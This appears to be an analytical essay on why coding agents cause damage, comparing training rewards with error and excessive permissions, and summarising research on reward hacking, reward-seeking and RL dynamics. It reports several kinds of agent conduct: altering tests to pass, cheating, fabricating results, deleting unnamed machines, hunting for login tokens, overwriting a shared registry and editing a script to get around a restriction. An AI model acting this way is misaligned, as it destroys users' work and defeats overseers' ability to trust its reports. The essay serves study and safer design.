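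| An agent alters tests so that they pass | Passing the tests | Yes | Yes, the code is still faulty | Gaming |
| An agent in training reverts a user's edits | Finishing the coding task | Yes, if the finished code works | No, but it destroyed something the score left out | Side effect |
| Sol runs a destructive clean-up on virtual machines the user did not name | Deleting machines 1, 2 and 3 | No | Yes | Guessing |
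| An agent deletes the home directory through a mistyped path | Deleting one unwanted file or folder | No | Yes | Plain error |
| A person has an agent send bulk pull requests for credit | A busy GitHub profile | Yes | Yes, the profile no longer reflects useful work | Human incentive, carried out by an agent |

The altered tests are the cases most like those in the older catalogues, and closely resemble GenProg's deletion of the files used to grade it. It is hard to tell how common they are among reported accidents, because Zhong and colleagues put them under "wrong goal", together with agents that deleted files the user had asked them to archive or rename. They cite three reports of altered tests as examples, but not all 76 reports in that category are gaming.

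The reverted edits are harder to classify because that depends on how broadly one defines the purpose of the score. If the score is meant to measure whether the code works, an agent that restores a file and then finishes the job has achieved the purpose, and the lost edits are a side effect. But the developer presumably wanted working code in order to build a useful assistant, and an assistant that destroys its user's work isn't very useful. Under that broader definition, nearly every side effect would count as gaming. The narrower definition is more helpful because it distinguishes an agent that fakes a result from one that achieves it but causes harm in the process.

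In the virtual machine case, the user's literal goal was to delete three named machines, and damaging three others did nothing to achieve it. Sol's commands did what it intended, but it had guessed which machines to target. The mistyped path also failed to achieve the user's goal, but that agent intended the right target and wrote the wrong command.

In the last case, the person wants the credit and the agent does the work, perhaps following its instructions perfectly. Many other unwanted pull requests come from beginners who believe their changes are useful.

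The classifications describe what an action achieved, not where the tendency to take it came from. Damaging the wrong machine served no goal in that session, but the model might have earned plenty of reward during training by habitually guessing.

### The case for training rewards

Many coding tasks in reinforcement learning score only the result. *MiRL* (2026), a paper on correcting misbehaviour in command-line agents, points out that a reward for passing tests gives no feedback on whether the agent misbehaved along the way. If two attempts pass the same tests but one also deletes a colleague's branch, both earn the same reward.

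Such a reward can also favour guessing. Suppose an agent can't find the machine a user named, and three others look equally plausible. It gets one point for finishing the task and nothing for failing or stopping to ask. Guessing then scores a third of a point on average and asking scores nothing, so guessing scores higher however poor the odds are.

Now suppose a wrong guess costs *c* points. If the agent has a probability *p* of being right, guessing is worth:

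p − c × (1 − p)

If an agent gains one point for a correct guess, loses *c* points for a wrong one, and scores zero for asking, guessing has a higher expected score than asking only when its probability of being right is greater than *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). With a penalty of three points, the agent would need to be more than 75% sure. The same model could learn to guess or to ask, depending on the size of the penalty.

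This account fits well with OpenAI's explanation that Sol overstepped because it was eager and read its instructions permissively. Both tendencies would help an agent earn a reward for completing a task, since a permissive reading leaves it more ways to finish.

OpenAI also saw Sol cheat on tasks and fabricate research results during internal use. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) notes that the evaluator METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. A model that learned to value completing tasks above everything else would be expected to cheat as well as take destructive actions.

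Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an openly released coding model, describes a case where the destructive action did serve the task. Beam overwrote a shared package registry, a store of software that other projects use, in three of five test runs where nothing else would unblock its work. Five runs are too few for a reliable rate, but the pattern is consistent with an agent that has learned to finish its task almost regardless of the harm.

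OpenAI's explanation is limited evidence that a reward for completion caused the model's eagerness. OpenAI judged misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning, and "eagerness" describes what it found there. To show that the reward was the cause, it would have to train copies of the model with different rewards and compare them. Instructions can also make an agent more persistent without any change in training, as OpenAI found with Sol.

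### The case for error and excessive permissions

The GitLab deletion of 2017 happened because an engineer ran a command on the wrong server, using an account that had permission to carry it out. That explanation doesn't require a theory of rewards, and many agent accidents look much the same.

An agent that deletes the user's home directory usually does not improve its score on any measure. It may also fail the task, and in one of the 2025 cases the agent deleted its own login details. Training that rewarded task completion would, if anything, discourage such deletions.

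Even a small error rate is enough to produce such accidents. If an agent gets the target of a command badly wrong once in 100,000 commands and a typical session contains 200 commands, it will make such a mistake about once in 500 sessions. Many of these mistakes would end in an error message in a sandbox, but some would wipe a disk if the agent had full access to the computer. The number of disasters could therefore rise sharply when users turn off the sandbox, even though the model's error rate stays the same.

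The incident reports support this to some extent. At least 96 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied must have involved both a model failure and a harness failure, since their counts for the two total 386. In one report, an agent corrupted a settings file while installing a tool and then deleted the file, losing the user's server settings and access tokens. In another, an agent trying to fix a missing header file removed all the software for building the project. The brief descriptions don't rule out that the agents were rushing to finish, but incompetence explains both incidents at least as well.

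The incidents that Wang and colleagues recreated are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the environment while keeping the models the same. Removing the hazard almost eliminated the reported mistakes.

Still, permissions determine how much damage a bad decision can do, but they don't explain why the agent made it. Explaining the cases as errors also works poorly where the agent did what it meant to do, as when Sol searched hidden folders for login details and Astra edited a release script to get around a restriction.

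### What the two explanations predict

The two explanations lead to different expectations about what would reduce the damage.

| Change | If training rewards are the main cause | If error and permissions are the main cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A more capable model | Fewer slips, but as much overstepping as before, or more | Fewer accidents of every kind per command |
| A reward that counts the damage | A large drop, at least in situations like those in training | Little change in mistakes that rarely come up in training |
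| Clearer instructions | Help where the model misjudged its limits, but not where it knowingly crosses them | Help with ambiguous requests, but not with mistyped commands |

The evidence on whether more capable models behave better is mixed. Several kinds of unsafe behaviour became more common from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 in tests by Jha and colleagues, and Sol overstepped more often than GPT-5.5. Both results favour the reward explanation. But Astra, which is more capable than Sol, received about half as many serious flags. Each new model was also trained differently from the last, so comparing releases can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of rewards. The deletions through `$HOME` show that a leading model can still make an elementary mistake.

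Agents stopped proposing out-of-scope actions once Yang and colleagues stated which objects they could change, and Astra almost stopped attacking outside systems once the instructions ruled this out more explicitly. An agent that pursued completion regardless of instructions would not have improved this much. At least in these tests, much of the overstepping seems to have happened because nobody had spelled out the limits.

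Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5, however, indicated that the model represented some of its destructive actions as transgressive while taking them, so wording the limits more clearly would probably do little to prevent those actions.

### Experiments that changed the training

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested the role of rewards directly by varying them for two models, one trained on assigned rules and the other on rules grounded in values. Each model went through either ordinary reinforcement learning on coding tasks or a version that rewarded cheating. The researchers then gave the models programming problems whose tests conflicted with the instructions, so a model could pass the tests only by cheating.

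| Training | Cheated, assigned rules | Cheated, rules grounded in values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary coding tasks | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| Tasks that rewarded cheating | 52% | 13% |

Rewarding cheating clearly increased it. Ordinary coding training mostly did not, and on a second set of impossible tasks, taken from real software projects, it reduced cheating below its starting level in both models. This counts against the broad claim that any training on completion teaches a model to cheat; whether cheating earns a reward matters more.

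However, ordinary training did raise the rate of lying on a separate test, from 18.6% to 25.2% in the model with assigned rules and from 18.2% to 22.7% in the other. Commercial training may also include more tasks in which cheating works, because developers don't notice every loophole.

*MiRL* addresses this by changing the reward. The agent trains by continuing partial sessions, 80 for each of eight kinds of misbehaviour, and is rewarded only if the tests pass and it avoids the misbehaviour.

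| Outcome | Reward for tests alone | Combined reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes the tests, avoids the misbehaviour | 1 | 1 |
| Passes the tests, misbehaves | 1 | 0 |
| Fails the tests, avoids the misbehaviour | 0 | 0 |
| Fails the tests, misbehaves | 0 | 0 |

The combined reward gives nothing to an agent that does nothing. This avoids the loophole in OpenAI's reward for leaving a simulated user's edits alone, which an agent could earn through inaction. But a careful failure and a destructive one receive the same combined reward, so an agent has no incentive to be careful on a task it can't complete. Many real accidents begin when an agent is stuck in this way, for example because a file is missing or a login is rejected.

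### Does the model care about the grader?

Højmark and colleagues asked more specifically whether training makes a model act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They call this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking because a model can learn a habit that earns high reward without having any beliefs about a grader.

A reward-seeking agent is hard to spot when the grader's criteria match what the user wants. The researchers therefore set up cases where the two conflict.

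1. They take two copies of the same model.
2. They train each copy further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are the other way round.
3. They give both copies the same coding tasks, without mentioning the preferences.
4. They measure how far the two copies differ. The more closely the code follows the grader's supposed taste, the more reward-seeking the model is.

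Stating both preferences matters because, if the documents covered only the grader's, a helpful model might assume that users wanted the same style and adopt it for their sake. The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified which of the three each model had been trained to please.

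They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents put parties other than the grader in conflict, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

In another test, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise in 87% of runs when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and in 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. The difference was smaller for an early version, which broke the promise in 40% and 24% of runs.

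The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it had seen any of the documents, so telling it that graders reward completion changed little. It may have already learned this in training. If so, that would support the idea that graders reward completion but usually not restraint, though the experiment wasn't designed to show this.

Training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 percentage points to 86.

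These results may not apply directly to destructive agents. The researchers measured coding style and broken promises, not deletions. They limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and the versions of o3 they used were not the ones OpenAI released. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the work on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's project for a course, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

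Most of Sol's overstepping probably came from a habit of pressing on rather than a plan to please a grader. OpenAI looked for signs that Sol was reasoning about how it would be graded or monitored. It found a fair amount in some tests, particularly those with impossible coding tasks, but very little when it replayed ordinary work sessions. Sol overstepped more often than GPT-5.5 in those replays.

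However, a model's written reasoning may not show whether it is aware of a grader. Højmark and colleagues cite an analysis of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that found signs of this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned a grader.

### Which habits spread during training

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The researchers want to identify which training pressures favour unwanted traits, so that developers can address the cause.

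A much simpler model gives the basic idea. Suppose a share *p* of practice attempts shows some trait. Then, roughly:

change in p = k × p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

Here *k* sets the size of each training step. Suppose an agent discards unfamiliar edits in 20% of its attempts. Those attempts earn 0.7 points on average, compared with 0.6 for the others, because they finish more tasks. Training then makes discarding more common, although nobody wanted it and no rule mentions it. If the developer subtracts 0.5 points whenever the agent discards a user's edits, the average for those attempts falls to 0.2 and training makes discarding less common.

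Changing the reward should work much better against common habits, such as guessing or overwriting, than against rare mistakes, such as wiping a home directory. Reflection trained Beam on more than 100 million practice attempts. A mistake that happened once in a million attempts would appear about 100 times in such a run, so training would have few chances to correct it. The mistake might not lower the score at all if the agent was working in a disposable copy and had already finished the task.

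Apollo Research reports verifying its own framework in experiments on several training set-ups and models. If such a framework can also predict the effect of a new reward, a developer could use it to check that reward for unwanted effects before paying for a full training run.

Varied training may also encourage models to seek reward. A trick that works in one kind of task earns rewards only there, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help in every task. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reward-seeking reasoning dominate by the end of training, even if it is very unlikely at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor. Apollo Research's framework similarly predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such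 as seeking reward.

Apollo's paper is about traits in general, and neither it nor the work by Højmark and colleagues measured deletions. Both are evidence that rewards can shape a model's goals, but they don't show how many of the database and file losses resulted from training.

### Choosing a remedy

The classification matters because a remedy for one failure can be useless against another. Backups can restore a deleted disk, for example, but they won't stop an agent from rewriting tests, where a better reward might help.

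When an agent games its reward, developers need to change what earns it. They can grade the code with tests the agent can't edit, or give no reward for attempts that alter the tests. But if the model has become a reward-seeker, this may only teach it to behave well where it expects someone to check. Højmark and colleagues raise this concern and cite earlier work in which alignment training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. Developers who change a reward should therefore also test the model on ordinary work unlike the training tasks.

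When an agent guesses what the user wants, the remedy is clarification. The user can specify the target and the limits, and the harness can give the agent an easy way to ask. Training can also help by penalizing a wrong guess more than a question. These measures don't prevent errors in a command when the target is already clear.

Errors should be handled with checks and recovery measures. The harness can check what a path refers to before deleting anything, a sandbox can block access to the rest of the disk, and a separate backup can restore what still gets lost. Telling the agent to be more careful is a poor substitute, since an agent that mistypes a path will treat it as correct.

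Rewarding an agent for preserving users' work helps prevent the kinds of side effects developers have thought of, and holding its changes for review can catch some of the others. Retraining the agent doesn't change the motive of people who send pull requests to improve their profiles, but projects can remove the benefit, as curl did when it stopped paying for security reports, or limit how much one person can send.

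Many accidents have more than one cause. In the PocketOS case, a different reward in training might have kept the agent from searching for a token, and asking first might have corrected its guess that the deletion would affect only staging. A token with narrower permissions would have made both the search and the wrong guess harmless.

Narrow permissions and separate backups are a sensible first step when nobody knows why an agent caused damage, because they limit the damage whether the agent was overeager or made a mistake. They help little with altered tests, since an agent often needs permission to edit tests to do its job.
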